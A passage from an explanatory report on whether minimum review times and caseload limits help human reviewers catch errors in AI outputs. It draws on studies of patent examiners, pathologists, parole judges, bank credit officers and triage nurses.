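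Evidence that more available time improves decisions doesn't show that a minimum-time timer would, because reviewers can wait it out. Suppose a workload allows six minutes per loan file and a timer enforces a minimum of two. A reviewer could read the applicant's bank statements for 40 seconds, wait for the timer and move on. The employer could truthfully report that it allows six minutes and enforces two, even though the reviewer spent only 40 seconds reading.

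### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The best field evidence on how review time affects quality comes from the US Patent Office. An examiner reads an application, searches earlier patents and publications for similar inventions, and decides whether to grant a patent. The law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who can't explain why it fails must grant the patent. Similarly, an AI output often takes effect unless the reviewer finds a fault.

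The office sets the expected hours per application based on the technology and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts the hours by roughly 10 to 15%. An examiner who handles applications in artificial intelligence gets 45.1 hours at GS-7 but 23.4 at GS-14.

Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these cuts to study how examiners behave when they have less time. They matched about 9,000 examiners to 1.4 million applications that the office decided between 2002 and 2012.

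Frakes and Wasserman compared the same examiner at different grades. Comparing senior examiners with junior ones would be misleading, because the people who stay and win promotion may always have been more generous. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so a promotion shouldn't bring an examiner better applications. To check this, the researchers looked at the share of applications from large organisations, which examiners can't influence, and found that it hardly changed across the higher grades.

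The timing of the changes also suggests that the cut in hours raised grant rates. Examiners granted more patents immediately after a promotion, then gradually fewer the longer they stayed at the new grade. If experience or rising pay made them more generous, their grant rates should have kept climbing between promotions. Grant rates also rose after the earlier promotions, which cut the hours without giving examiners the authority to sign off their own decisions. Examiners gain that authority at the top grades, and it might make them less careful, but it can't explain the earlier increases.

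| Measure | Average | Estimated change from GS-7 to GS-14 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 67.6% | +19.0 points |
| Share of rejections based on obviousness | 45.4% | −4.4 points |
| Share of cited earlier work that the examiner supplied | 54.5% | −4.0 points |
| Patents renewed after four years | 88.6% | −21.7 points |
| Patents renewed after eight years | 71.6% | −41.7 points |

Examiners made relatively fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner must combine several earlier documents. They also supplied a smaller share of the earlier work cited in the patents they granted, a rough sign that they searched less. The grant rate rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on how the researchers accounted for experience and other factors. The researchers estimate that the office would grant 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner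 had the hours given to a GS-7 examiner.

The renewal figures are harder to interpret and less convincing than the evidence on grants and rejections. Owners pay to renew patents they consider valuable, so Frakes and Wasserman take the fall in renewals as a sign that the additional patents were of low quality. But by their estimates, only about a quarter of the patents granted at GS-14 would be additional. Even if nobody renewed any of those, the renewal rate would fall by about 26 points rather than 42, so something else must have contributed. The researchers also could not rule out that supervisors informally checked promoted examiners less.

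It is safer to say that hurried reviewers tend to choose whichever decision takes the least work than to conclude, as Naito does, that they become more lenient. Naito's conclusion fits patents, where an examiner needs reasons to refuse an application but not to grant it. Where refusing is easier, a lack of time could make reviewers harsher. At Cigna, for example, the quickest thing a doctor could do was sign a batch of denials.

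Examiners in the study spend 19 hours on an average application, and losing some of that time shortens a search that could always go further. But a loan reviewer who goes from 12 minutes to six may lose something essential or nothing at all, depending on what the file contains.

### Time pressure in pathology

Experiments can vary the time directly and include an AI, though they are much smaller and shorter. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's prediction on the screen. In each session, they judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown.

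The AI improved the experts' estimates overall and made up for some of the accuracy they lost under time pressure. But experts also gave up estimates that had been right two weeks earlier and adopted wrong ones from the AI, at a rate of about 7%. The countdown made these errors larger but not more frequent.

To see why, the researchers modelled each final estimate as a weighted average of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's prediction. With equal weights, an expert who had said 40% and then saw a prediction of 60% would end at 50%. In fact, experts gave slightly more weight to their own estimate. Under time pressure, they gave the AI's prediction more weight than they otherwise did. More experienced experts relied on it less, as did those who had been more confident when they worked alone.

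With only 28 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in how often experts adopted wrong predictions. Everyone also worked alone first and then with the AI, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Rosbach and colleagues note that under time pressure, people relied more on automation in some earlier experiments and less in others.

The effects of the countdown and the AI partly offset each other, so a hospital that introduces an AI and cuts the time per image may see average accuracy hold steady. It could then wrongly conclude that its pathologists no longer need the time, even though their errors are now worse in the cases where the AI is wrong.

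### More time for uncertain cases

If hurried people rely on the AI, extra time should help them rely on it less. A test that predates today's language models supported this idea. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, with the help of a simple statistical model. They first practised on 15 students and were shown the right answers. They then had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case and could not move on until the time was up.

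In eight of the 36 test cases, the researchers reversed the AI's correct prediction to see whether participants would notice. Participants rejected 48% of these false predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other cases, they disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had. So the extra time helped where participants knew enough to spot the error. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, because the margin of error runs from about 1.5 to 27 percentage points for the 15 extra seconds.

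A second experiment tested how to divide a fixed amount of review time between cases where the model is confident and cases where it is uncertain. For example, a lender that averages six minutes per file could allow four minutes for each of the three-quarters of files where its model is confident, which leaves 12 minutes for each of the others. In theory, this is the best division if extra time improves decisions only when the model is uncertain.

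Rastogi and colleagues varied the time per case in a study with 479 people and 40 student cases. One group had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. Another had the same times and also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high. The comparison groups had either 17.5 seconds for every case or a random mix of 10 and 25. A further group worked without AI and had 25 seconds per case.

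| Group | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was wrong and its confidence low |
|---|---|---|
| Same time for every case | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random mix of times | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| More time when the AI was less confident | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |
| No AI | 61.9% | 61.8% |

Moving time to uncertain cases had almost no effect by itself. Participants caught more errors when they also knew that the AI was unsure, but no group saw the AI's confidence without getting the extra time, so the information alone may explain the improvement.

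People who worked without AI had the same 25 seconds for the uncertain cases. On the ones the AI got wrong, they were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who had seen the AI's answer. Seeing a wrong answer lowered accuracy far more than the extra time raised it. Participants who got more time only for uncertain cases also agreed less often with the AI's confident predictions. The researchers suspect that the long pauses made the AI seem worse than it was. A lender that varies review times would do well to tell its reviewers why.

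### Making people wait

In both of these experiments, participants could use the time to study the case and the AI's answer together. A wait can also come before the AI's answer appears. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such a wait as one of several ways to prompt people to think. They showed online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time.

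Some participants immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation. Others had to wait 30 seconds while a message said the AI was processing the image, or click to see the suggestion, or give their own answer first. The researchers analysed results from 199 people.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Prompt to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
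| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The prompts more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy rose by only one point, although a gain of 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong should have raised it by nearly five. This suggests that the prompts led participants to get more questions wrong where the AI was correct, though these small differences could be due to chance.

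The results for the wait didn't differ significantly from those for the other prompts, and each group was small. The experiment supports making people think before they see a suggestion, but it doesn't show that a 30-second wait is a good way to make them think. A minimum review time is also different from this wait, because the reviewer can usually see the AI's output from the start.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants answered each question, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. They also rated their trust in the AI after every question. When trust was high, they were more likely to switch from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. When the researchers made people with high trust wait ten seconds after the advice appeared, those people followed wrong advice less often and made more accurate decisions. Another delay, with a message that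 the AI was thinking, did not help.

This is the most direct support for a timer, but the groups in the paper's experiments were small, with about 30 online workers or 20 doctors in each. Participants also waited only when they had reported high trust in the software. An employer would have to guess when its reviewers' trust is high, perhaps from a long run of approvals.

Another experiment in *Adjust for Trust* gives a reason not to require a pause on every case. Participants had to wait 15 seconds before deciding whenever they saw an explanation of the AI's advice. Doctors who got an explanation for every case made less accurate diagnoses than doctors who got none. The explanations may have misled them, so the result doesn't prove that waiting does harm, but it does show that 15 seconds with plausible but wrong reasoning on the screen can be worse than no pause.

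The information people see during the pause may matter as much as its length. In the same study, when people's trust in the AI was high, showing them reasons it might be wrong reduced reliance on wrong advice by 10 to 23% and improved accuracy by 8 to 20%. The benefit was smaller when the reasons appeared on every case, possibly because people stopped reading them closely.

The literature review in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a similar pattern for pauses and questions in conversations with AI. People skimmed when there was too little interruption and found it a burden when there was too much. This doesn't establish one ideal pause length, because a pause that feels long for a spam post would go unnoticed on a mortgage application.

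Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, explain why delays may generally have a limited effect. The AI has already analysed the case, so the reviewer has to make sense of a finished answer by reasoning backwards from it, even if they had to form a view beforehand. They would rather involve people in the analysis itself, for example with software that asks them questions and recommends nothing. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test it.

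### The extra work of rejecting an output

A reviewer who rejects an output often has to do more than one who approves it, such as entering the right value or writing a justification. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this extra work discourages corrections. They showed 2,784 online workers tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The workers had to say whether the figure was right. Half of them also had to type the correct figure whenever they said the AI's was wrong.

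The people who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. They also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68% compared with 66% for the others. That difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference in either group.

The steady accuracy is less reassuring than it looks, because accuracy can rise even when reviewers miss more errors. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 20 are wrong. Without a typing requirement, reviewers miss 30% of the errors and wrongly reject 30% of the correct outputs. With it, they miss 35% and wrongly reject 25%. These rates are invented, but they change in the same directions as in the experiment. With the requirement, reviewers miss seven errors instead of six, which harms one more person, but wrong rejections fall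 from 294 to 245, so accuracy improves by nearly five points.

A minimum review time does not remove this incentive to approve. If every case takes at least two minutes and a rejection takes four more minutes of paperwork, approving is still much quicker. With 70 cases in a 420-minute day, ten rejections cut the average reading time per case from six minutes to about 5.4. The employer can remove this reason to approve by counting those 40 minutes of paperwork as part of the workload or by assigning fewer cases on such days.

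Another solution, recommended by Beck and colleagues, is to have one group judge whether outputs are right and another correct the ones it flags. This suits data entry better than decisions about people. A loan officer who finds that a debt on an applicant's file belongs to someone else has already done most of the work needed for the correction, and a colleague would have to repeat it.

### Seconds as a measure of scrutiny

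The emissions experiment gives little support for treating review time as a measure of care, though employers and inspectors may do so because software records it automatically. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it rightly or wrongly. They also spent about as long on tables with a wrong figure as on those with a correct one. Participants' total time had almost no correlation with their accuracy.

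In a more detailed analysis, Beck and colleagues divided participants into four groups by time spent and allowed for age, attitudes to AI and other factors. Slower participants were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers did not assign working speeds, so slower participants may simply have been more conscientious.

The kind of error mattered far more than the time spent on each case. Participants caught 82% of wrongly copied digits but only 31% of errors they couldn't recognise without understanding the reporting rules. Someone who doesn't know the rules can spend another five minutes on the table without finding the mistake. If reviewers at a lender miss a type of error however long they take, the lender should train them or send those files to a specialist.

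Longer decisions can even come with less attention to the facts of the case. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested a proposal that AI should give evidence for and against each option without recommending one. In the study, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age and education. Their answers were scored by the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the truth (1 if the stranger earned more than the median, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

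| Help from the AI | Average seconds per case | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 0.200 |
| Recommendation only | 41 | 0.173 |
| Evidence only | 56 | 0.185 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 57 | 0.201 |
| Evidence on request | 52 | 0.230 |

People who had access to evidence took 10 to 16 seconds longer to decide than people without AI, but there is no sign that their decisions were better. The differences in score were not statistically significant, so the groups' ranking by score may be due to chance. Only 63% of those who could request evidence opened both sides in every case.

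Kornowicz also asked participants how they had decided. Those without AI mentioned about three of the stranger's characteristics on average, while those with evidence from the AI took longer but mentioned fewer than two. They seem to have spent some of their time on the AI's arguments instead of the facts. Someone judging by logged review times would have thought their decisions were the more careful ones.

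The participants in the experiment were laypeople, and each had only four cases. Kornowicz cites another experiment, on house prices, in which a similar design improved decisions without slowing them down. The two experiments give no reason to treat review time as a substitute for checking the decisions.

People may also take longer because they are worried. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants deliberated longer when more depended on their decisions, but they also tended to follow the AI more often when it was wrong, though this result was not conclusive. An anxious reviewer might reread a file several times and then trust the software over their own judgment.

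### What a minimum review time can do

A minimum review time can rule out approvals that are too quick for the reviewer to have read the file. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs five minutes to read a 1,200-word file, so if they approve it after ten seconds, they haven't read it. A minimum of two or three minutes would prevent such approvals and still let an experienced reviewer skip the standard passages.

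When total review time is fixed, a minimum time per case can take time away from the cases that need it most. Suppose a reviewer has 420 minutes for 100 cases, of which 60 are easy and take a minute each. That leaves 360 minutes for the 40 hard cases, or nine minutes each. A three-minute minimum for every case raises the total for the easy ones from 60 minutes to 180, which leaves six minutes for each hard case, a third less. An employer can avoid this by setting a shorter minimum for easy cases or by lowering the caseload.

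A minimum review time cannot make reviewers scrutinize a case. Even those who read instead of waiting out the timer may only be looking for reasons to agree with the AI's answer. The patent study found that more time helped examiners, whose job requires them to search for evidence and explain their rejections. Those tasks gave them a use for the extra time and left records that the researchers could count.

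An employer can design AI review the same way, by hiding the output until the reviewer has opened the main documents and asking for a short note of the evidence behind approvals as well as rejections. A colleague can check a note that the income matches three payslips, but can't check the reviewer's reasoning from a log entry of six minutes. Writing the note takes time, so the employer has to include it in the case weight.

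## Does review get worse as the day and the caseload grow?

The capacity condition limits how many cases a reviewer can properly decide in a day, even if they never tire. Many supporters of caseload limits also expect the last case of the day to get a worse review than the first, even if both get the same time. If they are right, employers should stop assigning cases before the reviewer runs out of time.

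### Different causes, different remedies

People get worse at spotting a rare signal the longer they watch for it without a pause. The natural remedy for this vigilance decrement is a break or a change of task, which is the purpose of the EU's 20-minute limit for airport screeners. A caseload limit would not address the problem, because someone can watch even a nearly empty queue for too long.

Decision fatigue is the claimed tendency to choose the easier or default option after making many decisions. If it exists, a caseload limit is a direct remedy because it caps the number of decisions. The default for someone who checks AI outputs is usually to approve, while for a parole board it is to keep the prisoner in prison.

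A reviewer may also come to trust a tool that is usually right. That trust builds over weeks or months, and a lunch break won't undo it. A caseload limit only slows it, since even 20 cases a day adds up to about 4,400 in a working year. The employer needs to keep testing reviewers with seeded errors and retrain those who have stopped noticing them.

An employer with enough test results could tell these causes apart. If reviewers' error detection recovers after every break, they probably need more breaks. If detection falls as they decide more cases, regardless of how long the cases take, a lower caseload should help. If reviewers miss as many errors on Monday morning as on Friday afternoon, and more than they did six months ago, they have probably grown too used to the tool.

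### The parole boards

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from a study of Israeli parole judges. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days. Each judge decided 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, with two meal breaks dividing the day into three sessions. The share of requests granted fell from about 65% to almost zero within each session and returned to about 65% after each meal.

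Danziger and colleagues suggest that judges who have made many decisions choose the easier ruling, which is to refuse. Refusals took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings, and the written refusals were about half as long. When the researchers analysed the number of earlier cases and the minutes since the break together, only the number of cases predicted the ruling. This weakly supports limiting cases instead of hours, because the number of cases and the time since the break rise together so closely that the data can barely separate their effects.

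The fall to almost zero also depends on the last few cases of each session. According to the paper's supplement, the fall is about 45 percentage points instead of 65 if one counts only 80% of the cases in each session.

The finding depends on the order of the cases being unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, challenged this using data on 227 decisions from 12 hearing days and interviews with people involved in the hearings, including a judge and three lawyers. They argued that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session and were less likely to get parole. Hearing weaker cases last would lower the approval rate toward the end of a session even if the judge never tired.

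Danziger and colleagues replied that the fall remained when they accounted for whether the prisoner had a lawyer. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, points out that they did not report whether the fall was still as large.

Glöckner also showed that a judge who never tires could produce much of the pattern just by planning breaks sensibly. He simulated a judge who hears cases in random order, grants 36% of requests and has an hour before each break. Favourable rulings take longer, as in the real data. The judge can roughly guess how long the next case will take, and if it won't fit in the time left, she takes her break first.

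With five minutes left, only 12% of the cases that merit a favourable ruling would fit, compared with 46% of the others. Among the cases that fit, the share of favourable rulings is therefore

(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%

instead of 36%. The judge hears the longer cases after the break, and because more of them merit a favourable ruling, the approval rate jumps.

Override rates could mislead an employer in the same way if rejecting an output takes longer than approving it and reviewers save the long files for after lunch.

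Glöckner's explanation has gaps too. Danziger and colleagues say the judges knew nothing about the next case, which would prevent such planning. When Glöckner simulated a judge who couldn't guess the length of a case, the approval rate fell by only about 15 percentage points. Even that fall appeared only after he left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original study did, and let each ruling slightly resemble the one before. His simulations also started each session at an approval rate of about 45%, compared with 65% in the original study. They can't easily explain why so many of the day's first cases were approved, since a judge is unlikely to hold a long case overnight. Glöckner concludes that the original study overestimated the effect of case order, but he doesn't rule the effect out. He couldn't test his explanation on the original data because the people who supplied it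 didn't let the researchers share it.

Two of the original researchers have since studied the same setting with new data. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) examined 804 parole rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008. This time the approval rate fell from about 60% to about 30%, roughly half the original drop. After adjusting for the severity of the crime, the prisoner's record and other factors, they estimated that each additional case since the break lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points. At that rate, the tenth prisoner's chance is about 12 points lower than the first's.

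Meier and colleagues found that prisoners who appeared later were less likely to have a lawyer, which confirmed part of the earlier objection. None of the other 11 characteristics clearly varied with the order, and approvals still fell when they took legal representation into account. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that planning was the main cause.

The order of cases is still in doubt, partly because the two papers describe it differently. In the 2011 paper, the order depended almost entirely on when the lawyers arrived. In the 2025 paper, officials said the prison service had set it at random, though late vans and lawyers could change it. A fall probably occurred, but it was much smaller than the famous figure, and nobody has shown how much of it came from tired judges.

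If the order of the queue was close to random, refusing early release to prisoners further back did harm. Meier and colleagues estimate that each place further back raised a prisoner's chance of returning to prison by about one percentage point. They attribute this to the lower chance of early release.

### Credit officers at a bank

Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, studied work closer to the review of AI outputs and tried to estimate the financial cost of fatigue. They analysed 26,501 decisions that 30 credit officers at one large bank made in March 2016 on requests from business customers who had trouble paying and wanted to change the terms of their loans. The bank's software had already decided the relatively straightforward requests, about two-thirds of the total, so the officers handled the harder ones. They each decided an average of 46 requests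 a day and approved 40% of them.

Baer and Schnall compared loan approvals later in the day with those before 11:00, adjusting for loan size and risk and for differences between officers. For a typical request, the estimated approval rate before 11:00 was 36.3%.

| Time of decision | Change in approval rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 11:00–11:59 | −3.1 |
| 12:00–12:59 | −4.0 |
| 13:00–13:59 | −4.2 |
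| 14:00–14:59 | −2.3 |
| 15:00–15:59 | +0.2 |
| 16:00–16:59 | −0.8 |
| 17:00 or later | −3.8 |

Officers usually took lunch between 13:00 and 15:00, so the afternoon recovery could be due to rest. But the bank's system recorded only the time of each decision, so the researchers couldn't tell when officers were on a break or doing other work.

Baer and Schnall considered whether the criticisms of the parole study applied to theirs. An electronic system assigned the requests, so officers could not choose the order. Customers whose requests came up around midday were no less likely to repay than those in the early morning, which suggests that the requests were similar. Approvals took slightly longer than refusals, as they had at the parole boards, but the midday fall in approvals remained when the researchers adjusted for the time spent on each case.

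The cost estimate is less convincing than the pattern. Baer and Schnall calculated that officers would have approved 569 more requests if they had decided every case as they did before 11:00. The easier terms would have led about 32 more customers to repay, bringing the bank $509,023 that month. That is about $16,000 per additional repaid loan, but the median balance was only $3,570, so a few large loans may account for much of the total. The researchers also give no margin of error.

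The calculation also assumes that an approval makes repayment more likely. Customers whose requests were approved repaid more often (53% compared with 39%), and the difference remained after adjusting for the bank's risk measures. But the officers may have spotted signs of reliability that those measures missed, and approved customers who would have repaid anyway.

The calculation also treats the early-morning approval rate as the right one. It counts almost any additional approval as a gain, so it would also have shown a gain if officers had approved more requests at nine in the morning. It shows that officers refused more requests at midday, but not that they judged customers less accurately.

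The study also doesn't support a particular caseload limit. Baer and Schnall grouped decisions by time of day, not by how many the officer had already made. Some officers decided one request in a day and others as many as 134, but Baer and Schnall treated their noon decisions alike. If the bank had sent its officers home at 15:00 to prevent fatigue, it would have lost two hours in which they approved about as many requests as in the early morning.

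### Nurses at the start and end of a shift

The strongest test of decision fatigue found no sign of it. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, studied 174 nurses who answered Sweden's medical advice line. For each call, the nurse rated on a five-level scale how urgently the patient needed to see someone. The full data set contained 231,076 calls, but the main tests used much smaller parts of it.

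The researchers predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, because sending a patient to a doctor is safer than asking more questions. They also predicted that tired nurses would more often give their usual rating for that kind of complaint.

To test this, they compared nurses during the afternoon hours when two shifts overlapped. Morning-shift nurses had been at work for an average of 6.5 hours and had taken about 26 calls, while afternoon-shift nurses had been there for 36 minutes and had taken about four. Both groups answered calls from the same pool in an essentially random order, so a difference in their ratings would probably come from the nurses, not the patients.

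In 9,648 overlapping calls, the morning nurses' ratings were 0.07 of a level higher on average, a difference that chance could explain. The odds that they chose their usual rating were 7% higher, with a plausible range from 6% lower to 20% higher. A second test compared nurses' last calls before a break with their first calls after it, and the differences were small and the opposite of what was predicted. In all four main tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

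This design is stronger than those of the parole and bank studies in two ways. Andersson and colleagues published their predictions and methods before they had access to the data, so they couldn't search for a pattern and then explain it as fatigue. They also compared tired and fresh people at the same time of day, which matters because different patients call in the evening, when other clinics are closed. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls around 08:00 and to 19.3% around 18:00, a rise that could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of fatigue.

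The study's measurements were limited. Andersson and colleagues had no record of whether a rating was right, so they could not tell when a nurse missed the signs of a stroke but gave a typical rating. They also inferred shifts and breaks from gaps between calls and did not ask nurses how tired they felt. Software guided the nurses through patients' symptoms, which may have kept their ratings steady.

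The workload was also fairly moderate. Nurses took about 21 calls in a typical shift, with nearly five minutes between calls on average. The results are reassuring about the end of an ordinary shift at that pace, but an employer can't use them to judge whether someone could decide 200 cases a day, because none of the nurses had such a load.

Other null results support the same conclusion. Glöckner cites a joint experiment by 23 laboratories, with 2,142 participants, that found almost no effect of mental depletion. Many researchers have used depletion, the supposed loss of self-control after effort, to explain decision fatigue. The airport screeners in the earlier field study also kept up their detection over longer sessions, except when images arrived quickly.

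Published studies that support decision fatigue still outnumber those that don't. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 studies, 13 of them in healthcare. One of the five in finance examined 605,835 forecasts of company earnings and found that analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. Unlike most of the others, that study could measure accuracy. But analysts may leave the companies they know least until last, which would produce the same decline.

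The number of studies that support a fatigue effect is a poor guide to whether it exists, because researchers can interpret almost any trend as fatigue. Andersson and colleagues note that other researchers have attributed both more opioid prescriptions and fewer operations to doctors' fatigue. Few of those researchers had committed to a prediction beforehand.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

None of these studies tested whether tired people notice very rare errors, which may matter most for AI review. Parole judges and credit officers often had good reason to decide either way, whereas someone who checks a good AI system approves nearly every output and is nearly always right to do so.

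Rational inattention, the economic theory behind the nurse study, helps explain why this is a problem. Checking takes effort, so people stop when more checking no longer seems worth it. When that effort becomes harder to make, they check less and rely more on what they already expected, and a reviewer with a good AI system expects the output to be right.

Suppose a reviewer checks each output until the risk of a wrong decision falls to 1%. If 20% of the outputs are wrong, the reviewer has to look closely at each one. If only 1% are wrong, the risk is already that low before the reviewer opens an output, so they can meet that target by approving everything unread.

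Let *m* be the share of outputs that are wrong and *t* the risk at which the reviewer stops checking, whether to approve or reject. If the reviewer rejects a share *r* of the outputs, the errors divide into those among the rejected outputs and those among the approved ones:

*m* = *r*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *r*)*t*

Solving for *r* gives the share of errors that the reviewer catches:

*r*(1 − *t*) / *m* = (1 − *t*)(*m* − *t*) / [*m*(1 − 2*t*)]

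When *m* is no larger than *t*, the reviewer catches nothing. The table compares a fresh reviewer, who stops at a risk of 1%, with a tired one, who stops at 2%.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors caught when fresh | Errors caught when tired |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 92% |
| 5% | 81% | 61% |
| 2% | 51% | 0% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% |

Real reviewers don't calculate like this, and one who fears the consequences of missing an error would accept less risk. But the model shows that fatigue that hardly affects review when errors are common could do great damage when they are rare. A study that finds no effect of fatigue in work where both answers are common should therefore give little reassurance to someone who checks a system with a 2% error rate.

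Reviewers also get little practice at recognising rare errors. At 20 cases a day and a 2% error rate, a reviewer sees about two errors a week. If there are ten equally common kinds of error, each one appears about once every five weeks, by which time the reviewer may have forgotten what it looks like.

Seeded errors can help with both problems. In the model, if 2% of ordinary outputs are wrong and an employer plants errors in 5% of the queue, the reviewer expects almost 7% of cases to contain an error. A fresh reviewer then catches about 86% of errors instead of 51%. The benefit extends to real errors only if reviewers can't distinguish them from planted ones, and it ends when the employer stops planting errors.

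### Months with the same tool

In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of AI assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people change as they get used to a tool. They propose measuring a tool's effect on first-time users separately from the effect of having used it before, which they call habituation.

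Suppose reviewers make the right decision in 80% of cases without a tool. On their first day with it they get 88% right, but after six months they get 83% right on similar cases. The initial gain is eight percentage points, and habituation reduces it by five, to three. An employer who ran only a one-day trial would expect a gain of eight.

Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which appears when the tool is no longer available. If the same reviewers get 76% right without it, their accuracy has dropped four percentage points from its original level. An employer that plans to fall back on human review when its AI fails needs to know this figure.

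To measure all of these effects, Wang and Baiocchi would give some people the tool throughout a trial, withhold it from others, and give it to the rest for periods that start or end at different times. Their simulations showed that a common alternative gives misleading results. In that design, each person has the tool for a random selection of cases, so their experience with it also affects the cases they decide without it. The simulations included people who trusted the tool more over time, people who grew tired of its alerts and people who gradually learned when to rely on it. The researchers built in these behaviours, so the simulations can't show which is most common.

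Real users can come to rely on a tool more or less over time. Spatola describes growing reliance, while Wang and Baiocchi cite experiments in which people who saw a tool make mistakes early relied on it less afterwards. A reviewer's trust may therefore depend on the tool's mistakes in the first weeks, which is another reason to test reviewers regularly instead of assuming they all grow complacent.

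A tool can also lose people's attention by raising too many warnings. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model a judge who sees risk scores when deciding whether to release people before trial. In their model, the chance that the judge follows the tool in a case where they disagree is

*J* = *b* − *a* × *s*

where *b* is the judge's starting tendency to follow the tool, *s* is the average share of past cases in which the judge has seen a high-risk warning, and *a* determines how strongly those warnings reduce the judge's response. With *b* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.3, which are invented values, the judge follows the tool in 54% of disagreements if it has flagged 20% of people and in 42% if it has flagged 60%.

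Raji and Liu applied the model to data from a real experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a single judge saw risk scores in every second case. They simulated several judges, and when they lowered the score at which the tool flags someone, the tool appeared to have less influence on decisions. This result follows necessarily from the model's formula. Nobody observed the Wisconsin judge losing interest because of too many warnings. The researchers who ran the original experiment tested whether scores in earlier cases affected later ones and found no sign that they did, though Raji and Liu argue that the test could not have detected this kind of change.

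Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Raji and Liu cite a study in which even a few bad predictions of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, could make clinicians tire of the alerts. They also cite research in which people with limited capacity relied too much on a tool. Similarly, the pathologists in the countdown experiment gave the AI more weight when they had little time.

If judges behave as the model assumes, a caseload limit won't help. The formula depends on the share of people flagged, so a judge with 12 warnings in 20 cases responds as little to each warning as one with 120 in 200. The court would have to make the tool flag a smaller share of people.

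### Is there a general fatigue curve?

An employer could use a fatigue curve to set a daily limit only if people in different jobs got worse at roughly the same point and by a similar amount. Converting the reported effects to odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, makes it possible to compare their sizes. The table shows how many times higher the odds of choosing the default option were when people were supposedly tired.

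| Study | Comparison | Odds of the default, tired compared with fresh |
|---|---|---|
| Danziger and colleagues | Last and first cases of a session | About 35 times |
| Meier and colleagues | Late and early cases of a session | About 3.5 times |
| Baer and Schnall | 13:00–13:59 and before 11:00 | 1.2 times |
| Andersson and colleagues | End and start of a shift | 1.07 times, possibly no difference |

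The bank and nurse studies conflict less than their titles suggest. When the bank's approvals fell the most, the odds of refusal were about 21% higher, and the nurse study's plausible range for the increase in choosing the usual rating ends at 20%. An effect as large as the parole boards' is therefore very unlikely in work like the nurses', but the nurse study only just rules out one as small as the bank's.

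The timing of the decline varies as much as its size. At the parole boards, the decline began within a few cases of each break. At the bank, it came late in the morning, disappeared in the afternoon and returned after 17:00. The nurses showed no clear decline after six and a half hours. An employer who relied on the parole board results would stop reviewers after a handful of cases, while one who relied on the nurse results would have no reason to stop them during a normal shift.

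These studies don't show a general pattern in how review quality changes over the day or with caseload, and none of them measured how many AI errors people catch as their caseload grows. An employer that wants a limit based on fatigue has to test its own reviewers on its own cases. Until then, it can set a limit from case weights, which requires no assumption about fatigue.

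## Credit screening: checking a file against a score

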